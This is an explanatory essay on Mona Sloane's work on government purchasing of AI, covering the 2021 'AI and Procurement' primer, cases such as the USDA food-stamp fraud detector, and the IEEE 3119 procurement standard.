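# Mona Sloane's Work on Government Purchasing of AI and the IEEE Procurement Standard

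## How governments buy AI, and how the project began (to spring 2021)

Mona Sloane is a sociologist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and inequality. She worked at New York University (NYU) until 2023 and now teaches data science and media studies at the University of Virginia. In 2021 she led a project on how governments buy AI, together with Rumman Chowdhury, a political scientist who specialises in the ethics of algorithms, and the IEEE Standards Association, which writes technical standards for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The project produced a guide, *AI and Procurement: A Primer*, and led to work on an IEEE standard for such purchases. Purchasing is an easily overlooked part of AI policy. Agencies get much of their AI from private companies, and what an agency asks for before it signs a contract may determine how much it or anyone else can later learn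 about the system or change in it.

### The six stages of a purchase

Public procurement is the process by which a government plans, buys and evaluates goods and services from outside suppliers. The sums are large. The US federal government alone spends nearly $700 billion a year this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. Yet the field has no agreed definition, as Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI and Procurement*, even though few parts of government have more rules. Agencies use "purchasing", "contracting" and "acquisition" for the same thing, and federal, state and city bodies can all follow procedures of their own. A typical purchase still runs through six stages:

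1. Defining a need. The agency works out what it wants a product or service to do.
2. Writing a request for proposals (RFP). Officials turn the need into a document that describes the problem and the ideal solution, and invites companies to bid.
3. Soliciting bids. Companies send in proposals and budgets, which the public can sometimes read.
4. Selecting a vendor. After the deadline somebody picks a winner. Often this is a procurement officer, an official whose job is to buy things for the agency.
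5. Contracting. The agency and the vendor negotiate terms.
6. Execution. The vendor does what the contract requires.

Sloane and colleagues note that, in practice, an agency short of technical staff may let a vendor or consultant define its need, and that some vendors persuade an agency it has a need at all. In that case the purchase starts with a product, and nobody has systematically checked whether an AI system is the best way to deal with the problem.

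There is also a gap between this list and the authors' own definition of procurement, which includes evaluating what the money bought. The list stops at execution. For office chairs this hardly matters. Software that goes on learning from new data may behave differently in its second year from the way it behaved in the vendor's demonstration, and none of the six stages is set aside for checking. (The authors do ask for such checks elsewhere in the primer.)

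AI is hard to define. The "algorithm" that Stanford's medical school used to allocate COVID-19 vaccine doses, for example, was a set of criteria that people had written, with no training on data. Sloane and colleagues therefore treat AI as automated decision systems (ADS), a term they take from the legal scholar Rashida Richardson. An ADS is any software or process that uses computation to aid or replace government decisions affecting people's opportunities, rights or safety. The definition applies however simple the software is, and it includes programs that only analyse data and leave the final decision to an official.

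They also use the term "public use technology" for technology that public agencies use. This differs from public interest technology, which serves the public and can be built by anyone, inside or outside government. The distinction matters because a public agency, unlike a private customer, has to serve everybody. In an October 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Chowdhury gave the example of a product for women in tech over 35. Its maker can ignore everyone else, but a city that bought it would still have to serve all its residents.

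Public agencies also face stricter law. The Supreme Court case *Brady v. Maryland* requires US prosecutors to disclose information that could cast doubt on their evidence. In New Orleans, Kentrell Hickerson received a prison sentence related to gang involvement, and nobody told his lawyers about the use of Gotham, a data platform made by Palantir. He petitioned for a new trial but did not get one, so his case is a rather weak example of the rule's effect. Sloane and colleagues have a stronger example in the algorithms that set Medicare and Medicaid benefits, some of which violated people's right to due process.

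### When a purchase makes policy

The idea that an agency can make policy by buying software came to the project from law. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) starts with a criminal sentence in Wisconsin, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use up to the state's supreme court. When he then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, the Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question" but advised the Court to decline, saying it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about gender when it bought or used the program, and concluded that the state had left the matter to the vendor.

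They argue that designing a machine-learning system involves choices that benefit some people and harm others. The designer has to choose what the system should optimise, which measurable variable will stand in for the thing it predicts, what kind of model to use, what data to train it on, and how staff will work with its output. A fraud detector, for example, can err towards accusing honest people or towards missing cheats, and someone has to decide which error is worse. If a federal agency settled that question by writing a regulation, it would normally have to publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons that a court could review. But the Administrative Procedure Act, which imposes the duty of notice and comment, exempts matters relating to contracts. The duty therefore doesn't apply, they argue, when an agency buys a product in which the same decision has already been made.

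Procurement law does not fill this gap because its purpose is to protect price, competition and fairness among bidders. It generally lets only disappointed bidders challenge a contract, so a defendant with a bad risk score generally cannot. Mulligan and Bamberger call the resulting way of thinking a "procurement mindset" and want agencies to adopt a "policymaking mindset" instead.

To show how common the problem is, Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm along with substantial detail about how it was developed. Refusals alone are weak evidence of the problem, since an agency can know a good deal and withhold it, and most of the courts in the study claimed an exemption. The documents that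 agencies did supply are stronger evidence. In most cases they showed that the agency had no access to the algorithm or the model's design, and most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address.

Mulligan and Bamberger focus their remedy on design choices that limit an agency's later discretion and on value-laden choices between ways of carrying out a policy, rather than calling for a public hearing on every software setting. For these choices they propose shared teams of government technologists, impact assessments, and what they call contestable design, which lets staff see the value judgments built into a system and intervene as it changes.

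The argument is hard to extend beyond the federal government because the contract exemption is in a federal statute, which does not govern Wisconsin's courts or a city's purchasing office. States have their own procedural laws and cities buy under local rules, so somebody would have to work the argument out again for each. The issue is still current at the federal level. A recent essay on the blog Notice & Comment, *FAR from the APA*, raises the same conflict over SweetREX, an AI tool that an economics undergraduate created and that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations.

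David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, took up the problem in a symposium essay, *Acquiring Ethical Algorithmic Governance* (2020), which pointed to AI already in use at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, in Social Security benefit claims and in immigration control. A month later, Rubenstein published a report, *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that proposed changes to federal purchasing law. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted to bring these acquisitions under administrative law, whereas Rubenstein wanted to rebuild procurement law itself so that it would catch the ethical problems. Rubenstein complained on Notice & Comment that procurement law had been "a dangerous blind spot" for reformers. The full version of the proposal, *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), sets out reforms for each step of a federal purchase, from planning to the vendor's performance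 of the contract. Rubenstein concedes in the article that procurement law cannot solve every problem of government by algorithm.

Rubenstein's approach has practical appeal because the purchase will happen anyway, and an agency has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs. Its weakness is that it leaves questions of justice to procurement law and officials that have focused on price and competition. The project that Sloane and Chowdhury set up took its diagnosis largely from Mulligan and Bamberger, but its remedy was closer to Rubenstein's. Mulligan joined the project's discussions, and Rubenstein commented on the primer.

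### AI localism

Sloane came to the subject through her work on local AI governance. In February 2020 she and Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the GovLab, a research centre at NYU, published an essay with Project Syndicate, *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*. "AI localism" was their name for the efforts of cities and other local bodies to govern AI while national governments competed over it. They argued that national AI strategies were mostly business plans, and that local officials were closer to the consequences and could correct mistakes faster.

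Their examples included New York City's new Algorithms Management and Policy Officer and the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who had stopped a plan to replace their keys with facial recognition. They also warned that the tight networks that make local government responsive can let companies capture it, and that different cities' rules may be incompatible.

The essay, which The Financial Express reprinted as *Realising 'AI localism' potential*, does not mention procurement. Its closest example is Sidewalk Labs, the Alphabet company that planned to fill a part of Toronto with sensors and agreed to six guidelines for responsible AI after local groups protested. Although the case involves a city and a supplier, Verhulst and Sloane present it as an example of civic pressure and do not discuss what Toronto might have written into a contract.

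*The AI Localism Canvas* (Verhulst, Young and Sloane, 2021) gave officials a chart for identifying and assessing what their city was doing about AI. The GovLab dates the canvas to 2020 on its *AI Localism* project page. It came out of research at the IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, on cities' use of AI during the pandemic (*The Ethics and Practice of AI Localism at a Time of COVID-19*). Procurement is one of the chart's seven themes, which Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst list in *AI Localism in Practice*; others include transparency, public engagement and local law. The procurement theme covers new ways for public bodies to acquire AI from private vendors.

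Within roughly a year, procurement went from being absent to being one of the canvas's seven boxes. Three people wrote the canvas, so the change cannot be attributed to Sloane alone. The box itself does not make an argument about procurement, but the GovLab later drew one from the primer. *Procurement for Employing and Using AI* (2022), a GovLab blog post that Sloane reviewed, quotes the primer and on that basis calls AI procurement "an important governance tool of AI Localism".

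### A small grant and three roundtables

In the Carnegie Council interview, Sloane traced the project to conversations with Chowdhury during the pandemic, when both saw public bodies adopting automated decision systems faster than before. Chowdhury had been thinking about vendors for longer. At the consulting firm Accenture, she had watched companies buy algorithms from third parties in the mistaken belief that this shielded them from liability. In government, she saw too few people able to build such systems and a purchasing process better suited to "computers, widgets, or whatever". Sloane also hoped that if agencies wrote standards for audits and transparency into their purchases, those standards might "trickle down" to private buyers.

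Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a $25,000 seed grant for the project from the Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub, which the US National Science Foundation funds. Sloane was lead investigator, with Chowdhury and John Havens as co-investigators. IEEE and two parts of NYU also supported the project.

In its announcement, IEEE SA (the Standards Association) said that little research existed on AI, public procurement and risk. This was slightly unfair to Mulligan and Bamberger, who had written eighty pages on the subject. The project would look for concrete gaps in the way governments procured and developed these systems, match the gaps to risks, and create a new framework for purchasing guidelines and standards. It would begin with cities, which IEEE SA regarded as especially important customers for AI. A white paper would follow in late spring 2021 and lay the groundwork for a possible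 IEEE standard. Chowdhury thought the project might be the first to base procurement standards on a close examination of terms like "transparency", "accountability" and "justice". Sloane called procurement guidelines "a key mechanism" for supporting public accountability.

The team based the primer on three roundtables and its own research, and launched it on June 28, 2021. Sloane lists the roundtables' themes in *How to Innovate AI Procurement*, a report to the funder. One was about mapping the data science that public institutions were using, and another was about algorithmic justice and responsible AI. Only the third had procurement in its title, along with "governance innovation".

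Five people signed it. Sloane was principal investigator and Chowdhury co-principal investigator. Chowdhury had founded Parity, a company that sold algorithmic audits, and by the summer was running Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Havens, a collaborator, directed IEEE's global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems and connected the project to the standards body. The other collaborator, Tomo Lazovich, was a machine-learning researcher on Chowdhury's team at Twitter. Luis C. Rincon Alba, an artist and doctoral candidate in performance studies at NYU, was the research assistant. The text is their reflection on the discussions, and they state that it does not represent the opinions of the participants, who are named at the back.

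Sloane mentioned about 30 experts in the interview, but the primer lists 35 names. By the first job given for each, 13 worked at universities or university research centres, including Mulligan, Verhulst and the internet scholar Safiya Noble. Seven came from think tanks and policy institutes such as Brookings and the Urban Institute. Ten belonged to other organisations, mostly nonprofits and advocacy groups, but also the New York Public Library and IEEE itself.

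The other five were from government: a director at the Swedish Transport Administration, a technology project manager from Amsterdam, a product director from San Francisco's digital services, the head of the New York mayor's operations office, and Fabian Rogers, a constituent advocate for a New York state senator. Rogers had been a tenant at Atlantic Plaza Towers involved in the facial recognition dispute that Verhulst and Sloane wrote about in 2020.

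Nobody on the list has the title of procurement officer, although some of the five may well have bought software. Procurement officers often make the choice at stage four, and the primer later recommended a network that included them. The team had gathered people who study automated systems, people who campaign about them and a few who run public services, and it drew its account of what goes wrong when a government buys such a system largely from their discussions.

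## The 2021 primer: where AI and purchasing rules conflict

### The food-stamp case

The primer's main example is a system that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) used to find fraud in food stamps, the federal benefit that helps people on low incomes buy groceries. The fraud was shops giving customers cash for their benefits. Customers pay with an electronic card, and the system searched the purchase records for unusual patterns.

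By April 2002 the USDA had barred three Somali-owned shops in Seattle from taking food stamps, according to The Seattle Times' *USDA disqualifies three Somalian markets from accepting federal food stamps* (2002). The shops sold halal meat to Muslim families from East Africa. In a letter to one shop, the agency complained of purchases of several hundred dollars, when the average for that type of shop in Washington state was $13.83. Some purchases were for even dollar amounts, and several households had made large purchases within minutes of one another at a shop with one cash register. The owners said this was because families came once a month, sometimes together in one car. They phoned ahead for a certain dollar amount of beef or goat, and the shop had the order ready when they arrived.

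Sloane and colleagues took a case from Mulligan and Bamberger and matched it to the stages of a purchase. The agency needed to detect fraud, and the vendor, they write, assumed that unusual transactions would be fraudulent. That assumption was wrong for customers who shopped in groups and froze the meat for weeks, and an official who buys an off-the-shelf product is unlikely to ask about it.

The case is a good example of a bad assumption but a rather weak example of a bad purchase, because neither the newspaper nor the passage in Mulligan and Bamberger mentions a vendor or a contract. The primer also describes the USDA as looking for a system in 2002, when the system must already have been running. It calls the system "fundamentally incorrect", but when The Seattle Times reported on the case, two of the three owners were still waiting for a review and nobody had established that the shops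 were honest. Still, the owners' explanations show that the system could not distinguish a monthly trip for goat meat from fraud, which is enough to support the primer's argument.

The primer mentions only in passing a stronger case, in which outside vendors designed the technology and the errors were counted. In 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment insurance fraud. Over two years it accused more than 40,000 people with no human involvement, and an audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*).

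### Choosing the measure of success

A hypothetical example illustrates the choice between missing fraud and accusing honest people. Of 10,000 shops, 100 are fraudulent, and two vendors each offer the agency a system for detecting them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Shops flagged | 500 | 60 |
| Fraudulent shops caught | 90 | 50 |
| Honest shops wrongly flagged | 410 | 10 |
| Share of flagged shops that are fraudulent | 18% | 83% |
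| Share of all shops judged correctly | 95.8% | 99.4% |

If the RFP requires a system that catches at least 80% of fraudulent shops, only A qualifies, but if it requires that at least 80% of flagged shops be fraudulent, only B does. Choosing A over B catches 40 more fraudulent shops but also flags 400 more honest ones. That may be acceptable when a flag leads to a phone call, but it is much harder to defend when a flag leads to a ban. Choosing between these requirements is a policy decision, though it can end up as one line in a list of technical requirements.

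Asking for overall accuracy doesn't avoid the choice. A system that flagged nobody would judge 99% of shops correctly and beat system A. The table also doesn't show whose shops are misjudged. B would look excellent even if all ten shops it misjudged were halal grocers. Mulligan and Bamberger argue more generally that a model fitted to everybody hides the habits of small groups, so whether to build one model or several is a policy decision. Audits face the same problem, because somebody has to pick which of dozens of fairness measures to test. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, from ICLR Blogposts, calls that choice political rather than technical.

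### Six tension points

The primer lists this problem under definitions, one of six "tension points" where AI and existing purchasing practice conflict. "Success" is one of several disputed words. Amsterdam and Helsinki have described their algorithms in public registers, New York City in compliance reports and Berkeley in an ordinance. Each city uses its own terms, which makes it hard to catalogue what government uses. "Justice" also means different things to different people, and Sloane and colleagues want people who have suffered injustice because of AI to help define it. "Audit" has no agreed meaning either. Chowdhury told the Carnegie Council that this was her "personal sticking point", because laws had begun to require audits without defining them.

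Governments wrote elaborate purchasing procedures to prevent abuse, but the vendors best able to comply are mostly large ones. Those vendors win long contracts, and agencies build their work around the products, which makes switching harder every year. Sloane and colleagues expect the lock-in to spread to auditing as vendors that already have government contracts start to offer audits. An agency could then end up paying a company to check the company's own work. Sloane and colleagues also want risk assessments to continue after the contract is signed, because some faults appear only in use.

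Differences in speed, which the primer discusses under institutional structures, make the lock-in worse. Government policies tend to have a ten-year horizon, according to DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist who took part in the roundtables. Politicians want results before the next election, and companies move faster still. Chowdhury described a start-up that waits a year for a contract, another for staff and money, and a third to get onto somebody's schedule. Many start-ups don't bother, which leaves the contracts to the usual suppliers. The primer also uses this heading for a different complaint, that talk of "government" leaves out Indigenous governments and that purchasing rules can prevent First Nations from controlling their own infrastructure.

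The point about incentives is the most interesting of the six. In this account, checks on a purchase can be missing even when nobody is corrupt or careless. The buyer wants quality and the seller wants money, but once an agency has identified a problem and has a budget, both want to sign quickly and have reason to present technology as the most efficient solution. An impact assessment would slow them down. The people whom the system will judge have no part in the negotiations, and the procurement officer, whose job is to buy efficiently, gets no reward for raising their interests.

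The heading "technology infrastructure" covers what happens afterwards. Agencies that cannot build AI themselves rely on vendors, who can invoke trade secrecy to withhold their models and training data. Both parties pay more attention to the promised result than to how the system works. Once other services depend on the system, officials are unlikely to remove it, even after somebody has proved harm. Sloane warned in the interview of an "uninformed shopping spree" for systems "which we then cannot take down".

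The primer gives no details about its example, sensors in street lights, but the later history of food stamps supports its argument. In 2017 the USDA disqualified more than 1,600 shops, hundreds of them mainly because of an algorithm called ALERT, according to The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program* (2018). The USDA had commissioned ALERT, which was probably the system behind the Seattle cases, although neither account of them names it. The agency said its staff, not ALERT, decided whom to investigate. But an analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than ten years testified to having no idea who had set its thresholds.

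Shops with Somali customers kept getting into trouble. In 2009 the USDA disqualified one in Lewiston, Maine, after an investigation that drew on ALERT data and store visits, according to Midpage's summary of *Hajifarah v. United States* (2011). In an appeal to the USDA, a halal market in San Diego argued that the community it served fully explained its flagged transactions. Some of these shops may have broken the rules, but years later other owners had to give the same explanation that the Seattle owners gave in 2002.

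The last tension point is liabilities. A vendor may have its own suppliers, and when the finished system harms somebody, it may be unclear whether the vendor or a supplier is responsible. Sloane and colleagues add that companies try out products in places where the law protects people least, and that local agencies then deploy them. Here the primer comes closest to specifying what a contract should contain. It lists allocation of liability, warranties, clear terms on trade secrets, insurance for AI incidents and monitoring after deployment, but does not supply wording for any of them.

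### Five narrative traps

Sloane and colleagues also warn against five "narrative traps", common claims about AI procurement that they think misdirect reform. One is "We must engage the public", which is surprising because few people who care about accountability would object to it.

The primer argues that the slogan commits nobody to anything. "Engagement" could mean a vote, a place on the panel that picks the vendor, or a meeting after the agency has signed, and communities cannot easily demand something undefined. "The public" is just as vague and has historically excluded some communities. The slogan also shifts responsibility, because if residents have to catch the risks, officials can blame them for missing one. The primer even calls the slogan a sign that officials have failed to represent the public, or are about to.

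The primer draws on Sloane's earlier work on participation, citing *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper she wrote with the anthropologist Emanuel Moss and two others. Her CV also lists a 2024 article on the subject, *Controversies, contradictions, and "participation" in AI*.

The primer calls for public participation that is early and "non-extractive," which presumably means that people get something in return for their time and knowledge. It recommends that agencies use procurement to define what engagement means and who the public is in each case, guided by local communities and advocacy groups. Agencies should publish the result and make clear who is responsible for what. For food stamps, an RFP might have required the vendor to show its list of suspicious patterns to shopkeepers from several communities before the system went live, and the agency to answer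 their objections in writing. A Somali grocer would probably have seen immediately why even-dollar purchases shouldn't be treated as suspicious.

But someone would have had to think of inviting a Somali grocer. Mulligan and Bamberger note that the groups that matter may emerge only from exploring the data. Early engagement therefore cannot be enough, and people also need a way to object once the system is running. The remark about failing officials also goes too far, because an agency that invites comments on a draft regulation is doing its job.

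Another trap is the demand for simple definitions. Words like "bias" and "the public" can obscure differences between people, so the primer advises writers to ask who has been left out and to describe systems in context. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the primer, which calls for clear definitions that work across agencies. A definition can be clear without being simple, but the primer gives no example of one, which would have helped officials writing RFPs.

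The primer also rejects the claim that "the main threat is the government use of data". It argues that this claim draws attention away from companies, which often hold more data than agencies and face looser rules. Purchasing rules could require agencies to disclose what data a vendor will collect, own or receive, and for what purpose, including by-products such as a model that the vendor improved with public data. Disclosure is a good idea whether or not one accepts the primer's argument for it. The food-stamp case is evidence against that argument, because the records came from a government programme and only the government could shut a shop out of it, however much data a company held.

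A single shared incentive, such as avoiding fines, may not be enough to bring everyone into line, because a vendor that answers to shareholders and an official who must keep to a budget may each have stronger reasons to carry on as before. Sloane and colleagues suggest first working out what drives each party, then designing measures to suit.

The last trap, which they say they want to avoid themselves, is the belief that "We can create change in AI design and deployment through procurement alone." Agencies differ too much for one reform to work everywhere, and purchasing rules are hard to revise as new risks emerge. The remedy is to spell out what procurement officers can and cannot influence, to create public registers of the systems already in use and, above all, to build a network of officials, researchers and advocates.

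The registers matter because a better RFP does not affect systems an agency already has. ALERT, for example, had been screening shops for years when the primer came out. Better purchasing also does not change what an agency wants to buy, a deeper limit that the primer does not discuss. If an agency wants a harsh fraud detector, a well-run purchase will get it one that works as specified. Gilman argues that the trouble with such systems starts with a presumption that people on benefits are cheating, and wants governments to start from the aim of supporting them instead, which is a change procurement officers cannot make.

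### Four calls for action

The primer ends by recommending that agencies redefine the purchasing process, create meaningful transparency, build a network and cultivate talent.

Redefining the process means allowing "ample time" to document the problem that a system should solve, hearing affected communities, and being able to go back when something goes wrong. The primer doesn't specify how much time, who must hear the communities, or what a contract would have to contain for an agency to go back. The call for transparency is more usable because an agency could turn it into a form. It asks for standards for communicating a system's goals, assumptions, risks and harms, and guidelines for recording them. The primer describes the network's membership but doesn't give it a host or budget. It also recommends training that combines technical subjects with the study of ethics, inequality, racism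 and feminism, and more jobs for people with that training. None of the four recommendations specifies which body must act or by what date.

This was partly deliberate. The primer aims to equip readers with knowledge and tools "rather than prescribing abstract pathways", and it gives three questions for each tension point instead of instructions. Sloane said in the interview that people should take the tension points into their own organisations, because somebody working on public health in a city faces different problems from somebody in education or transport. Those differences are a fair reason not to write one contract for everybody.

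But many of the eighteen questions only restate the problem. One is by what mechanisms procurement can "mandate the opening up of the 'black box'", which is what an official worried about secret models would want the primer to explain. A large city with lawyers and data scientists could work out an answer. A sample clause to adapt would have been more useful to the agencies that the authors worry about most, which have so few technical staff that vendors define their needs for them. Chowdhury said that the team had wanted to give people "actionable items" and not another very long document. The primer is fairly short, at 51 pages, but it explains the problems better than it explains what officials should do about them.

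### Audits and the private market

Sloane hopes that public standards for audits, transparency and accountability might "trickle down" to private buyers, which is a larger claim about what procurement can do. She did not explain how in the interview. Most likely, a vendor that has to document and test a product for a city would find it cheaper to sell the same version to everybody.

Government purchasing standards might spread to private products, but only if government is a big enough customer and the public and private products are the same. The primer gives some reason to doubt the second condition because it insists on the difference between public and private use. A vendor could make a special version for government and leave the private one unchanged. Sloane offered no example of a standard that had spread in this way.

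If agencies start requiring audits before anybody has settled what an audit is, private buyers who follow their lead may adopt little more than the label. In March 2021, three months before the primer appeared, Sloane warned in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" because nobody had clearly defined them. Worse, they could lend respectability to products that rest on pseudoscience and should not exist. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites her work for a similar point, that companies in the hiring industry may co-opt the results of even a well-executed audit.

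Her fullest answer came in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, a paper on hiring software. In it, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that an audit should test the assumptions behind a tool as well as its results. A typical audit might check whether a program that scores job applicants favours men over women, but it would not check whether the trait the program is supposed to measure exists or predicts anything about the job. The paper offers a matrix with seven entries: the tool's name, the hiring stage where it is used, its goal, its data, how it works, its assumptions, and its "epistemological roots", meaning where those assumptions came from and what critics have said about them.

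One of the worked examples is Pymetrics, which screened applicants by their scores in games, on the assumption that these scores predict success at work. Sloane and her co-authors trace this assumption to the idea that ability is innate and can be revealed by tests, an idea they say is rooted in eugenics. That history is a reason for suspicion, but only evidence can show whether the games predict success. The matrix is more persuasive where it leads to a test. Personality software, for instance, assumes that personality is stable, so an auditor can submit the same person's CV in two file formats. If the personality result changes, the software is faulty. Sloane and her co-authors suggest similar checks for the risk scores that public bodies use. A score meant to describe a person should not change if only their ZIP code changes.

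The approach suits the food-stamp case. A USDA spokeswoman told The Seattle Times that the transaction records did not immediately show whether a shop's owners were immigrants or which community it served, so an audit comparing error rates between ethnic groups would have needed more information. An auditor who wrote down the assumption that unusual buying means fraud could have questioned it without knowing anything about the owners.

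Auditors inside a company have access to the model but little credibility, while outside auditors have credibility but little access. The authors mention that a potential client can also run an audit. A public agency that has not yet signed a contract is well placed to do this, because it can make access a condition of the sale. But tracing a tool's origins takes interviews and archival research, and the authors want social scientists, psychologists and historians on the team. Few city purchasing offices could afford this. The authors filled in their own examples from public information and archival research, and they describe the matrix as a proposal that still needs testing in practice.

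Even a thorough audit starts after somebody has decided to consider a product. Sloane told the Carnegie Council that buyers should begin earlier and ask who says there is a problem, who has a say in defining it, and who decides that it needs technology at all. She added that many people had said this before her. The answers can affect what an agency buys. In 2014 the USDA put food-stamp fraud at 1.5% of benefits, while government overpayments were 2.27%, according to The Intercept. An agency that asked recipients and shopkeepers what was wrong with the programme might have looked for a different system, or none.

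## From the primer to IEEE 3119, and Sloane's later work (2021 to 2026)

The IEEE standard starts by defining the problem, as Sloane wanted buyers to do. IEEE approved the project, numbered P3119, on September 23, 2021, less than three months after the primer came out. It published the standard, IEEE 3119, on May 23, 2025. Sloane called the working group an outcome of her project with Chowdhury, but other people led the drafting.

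### Who wrote the standard

The group's chair was Gisele Waters, who has a doctorate in educational psychology and came to the subject while developing a clinic for older patients. She found that the clinic's legal and technical experts did not understand how AI changed diagnostics and privacy, and that no standard existed to help them. Waters recalls in IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that she was approached as a member of the group behind IEEE 7000, a standard for handling ethical concerns during system design. She also helped write the request that set the new project's scope. The group started with 48 volunteers, most of them North American, from twelve countries, and first met on October 21, 2021.

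Cari Miller, a corporate strategist, came to the group from doctoral research on the risks of AI at work. On a 2025 podcast from NASPO, the National Association of State Procurement Officials, she said she kept wondering why employers had not stopped bad products "at the procurement doorstep". On the same podcast, Waters described leading an international group of lawyers, social scientists, AI developers and others from 2021 to 2025.

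The part that Sloane, Chowdhury and Havens played is less clear. Waters names none of them when describing how the standard began, but there are signs of a connection. Havens directed the IEEE initiative that produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, the principles on which the standard's process is based. Waters uses the primer's term "public use technology" and describes automated decision systems in nearly the primer's words, although the description could have come from Richardson. Sloane's CV lists a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article by Waters and Miller, *A How-To Guide on Acquiring AI Systems*, among her media mentions, so the article presumably refers to her or to the primer. These signs make it likely that the three helped to bring the standard about, but they are not evidence that any of them drafted it.

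### What a buyer does at each step

The primer's description of an ordinary purchase also had six stages. The standard divides the work differently, with separate evaluations of the vendor and the product, and it ends with monitoring, which the primer did not list.

The buyer starts with problem definition, which means describing a need that AI may or may not be able to meet. On NASPO's podcast, Miller advised buyers to look for the root cause first and then ask whether using AI would be too risky. If the risk seems tolerable, the buyer still has to decide whether it is willing to work to reduce it. Miller wants buyers to decide this before the purchase begins, because many assume they can tell the vendor to take care of everything.

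During solicitation preparation, the buyer turns the need into requirements that bidders must meet. IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* gives three examples: openness about data, mature governance, and the ability to adapt as regulations change. For a food-stamp fraud detector, the RFP could require bidders to disclose which shopping patterns their systems flag and their evidence that those patterns indicate fraud.

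The buyer then evaluates the vendor and the solution (the standard's word for the product). Separating them makes sense because a well-run company can sell a system that doesn't suit the people an agency serves. A fraud detector that works well on supermarkets may fail on halal grocers, even if the vendor has a good record. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training*, the course based on the standard teaches buyers to assess whether a product is fit for purpose, safe, explainable and built with good inputs.

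Contract negotiation turns the buyer's requirements into obligations. One participant in the course mentioned clauses on the intended use, the data, controls on the algorithm and supervision after deployment. Miller calls the arrangement "a two-way street". The vendor has to supply technology that works, and the buyer has to use it properly and have its own procedure for handling incidents and providing redress. If a fraud detector wrongly flags a shop, for example, the vendor can correct the software, but only the agency can let the shop take food stamps again.

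Contract monitoring covers what happens once the system is running. Miller described a local government, she thought in Tennessee, that fitted its rubbish trucks with AI to detect potholes, a clever idea since the trucks already drive down every street. Then the system began sending back information about homeless people's camps. Miller was retelling somebody else's story and gave few details, but it is a good argument for monitoring, because a buyer could have checked the vendor and the pothole detection thoroughly and still not have expected this.

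### Two of the tools

Waters told NASPO that the standard contains "over 26 tools". IEEE counts 26 tools in the training on a European page advertising the course, but IEEE SA says the training covers only a selection of the standard's tools. The standard therefore probably contains about 26 tools, perhaps slightly more. The tools include an analysis of the buyer's appetite for risk, registers of procurement risks, and rubrics for scoring vendors.

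A risk register, a common tool in project management, is usually a table with a row for each risk, listing its likelihood, its severity, the planned response and the person responsible. In the food-stamp case, one row might have covered the risk that the system would mistake large monthly purchases for fraud. The mistake would be likely in some neighbourhoods, and the harm would be severe because a shop could lose much of its income. The planned response might be for an official to visit the shop and hear the owner's explanation before any ban.

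The most useful column might be the one naming the person responsible. The ALERT analyst could have used a well-kept register to find out who had set the system's thresholds. But people can only enter risks they have thought of. Officials who didn't know how Somali families bought meat would have left that risk out, and the register would still have looked complete.

An agency can use a scoring rubric to compare bidders on several criteria. The hypothetical example below uses scores from 1 to 5 and weights the agency chose.

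| | Weight | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40% | 5 | 3 |
| Features | 30% | 5 | 3 |
| Openness about data and testing | 30% | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted score | | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Vendor X wins even though it discloses almost nothing. If the agency swaps the weights for price and openness, Y wins by 3.8 to 3.4. Y also wins under the original weights if the agency rejects any bidder that scores below 3 on openness. A rubric therefore makes an agency write down its priorities, which is better than a choice nobody can reconstruct later, but it doesn't ensure that those priorities are good. An agency that mainly wants a low price can set the weights to get it.

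### What became of the tension points

A procedural standard is well suited to addressing the primer's complaints about definitions, liability and faults that appear only in use. The working group's first task was to agree on terms, starting from a worldwide collection of definitions. The buyer and vendor can divide responsibility during negotiation, and monitoring gives the buyer a reason to keep checking the system after signing. The standard is more useful than the primer's eighteen questions for an official who has to run a purchase next month.

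The standard does less for public participation. In 2021 Waters wanted the group to ask how citizens could take part in evaluating AI during a purchase. IEEE (2025) still lists "robust public engagement" among the standard's purposes and includes public engagement and human rights in its keywords. But the six steps follow the dealings between buyer and seller, and none is specifically about the people a system will be used to judge. IEEE SA names partners, vendors and suppliers as the "three key stakeholder groups" in the process. A buyer can still invite residents to help define the problem, but listing engagement as a purpose doesn't specify who takes part, when, or with what power. This was also the primer's criticism of the word "engagement".

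The partners on that list are outside organisations that advise on the early steps. One of IEEE SA's examples is a technology integrator, a company that helps to install systems and so has some interest in finding that the agency needs technology. Sloane and her co-authors had earlier warned against letting vendors and consultants define an agency's needs.

Incentives are even harder to turn into procedure. Miller described the traditional procurement officer as somebody whose pay depends on saving money. She recommends a larger team that includes a programme manager, technical and legal staff and, for some purchases, an ethicist. The standard defines the competence such a team should have, which according to Waters includes the ability to adapt to changing circumstances. A larger team will probably notice more problems, but its members may still share a budget and a deadline, and anyone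 who wants to stop the purchase will still annoy the others.

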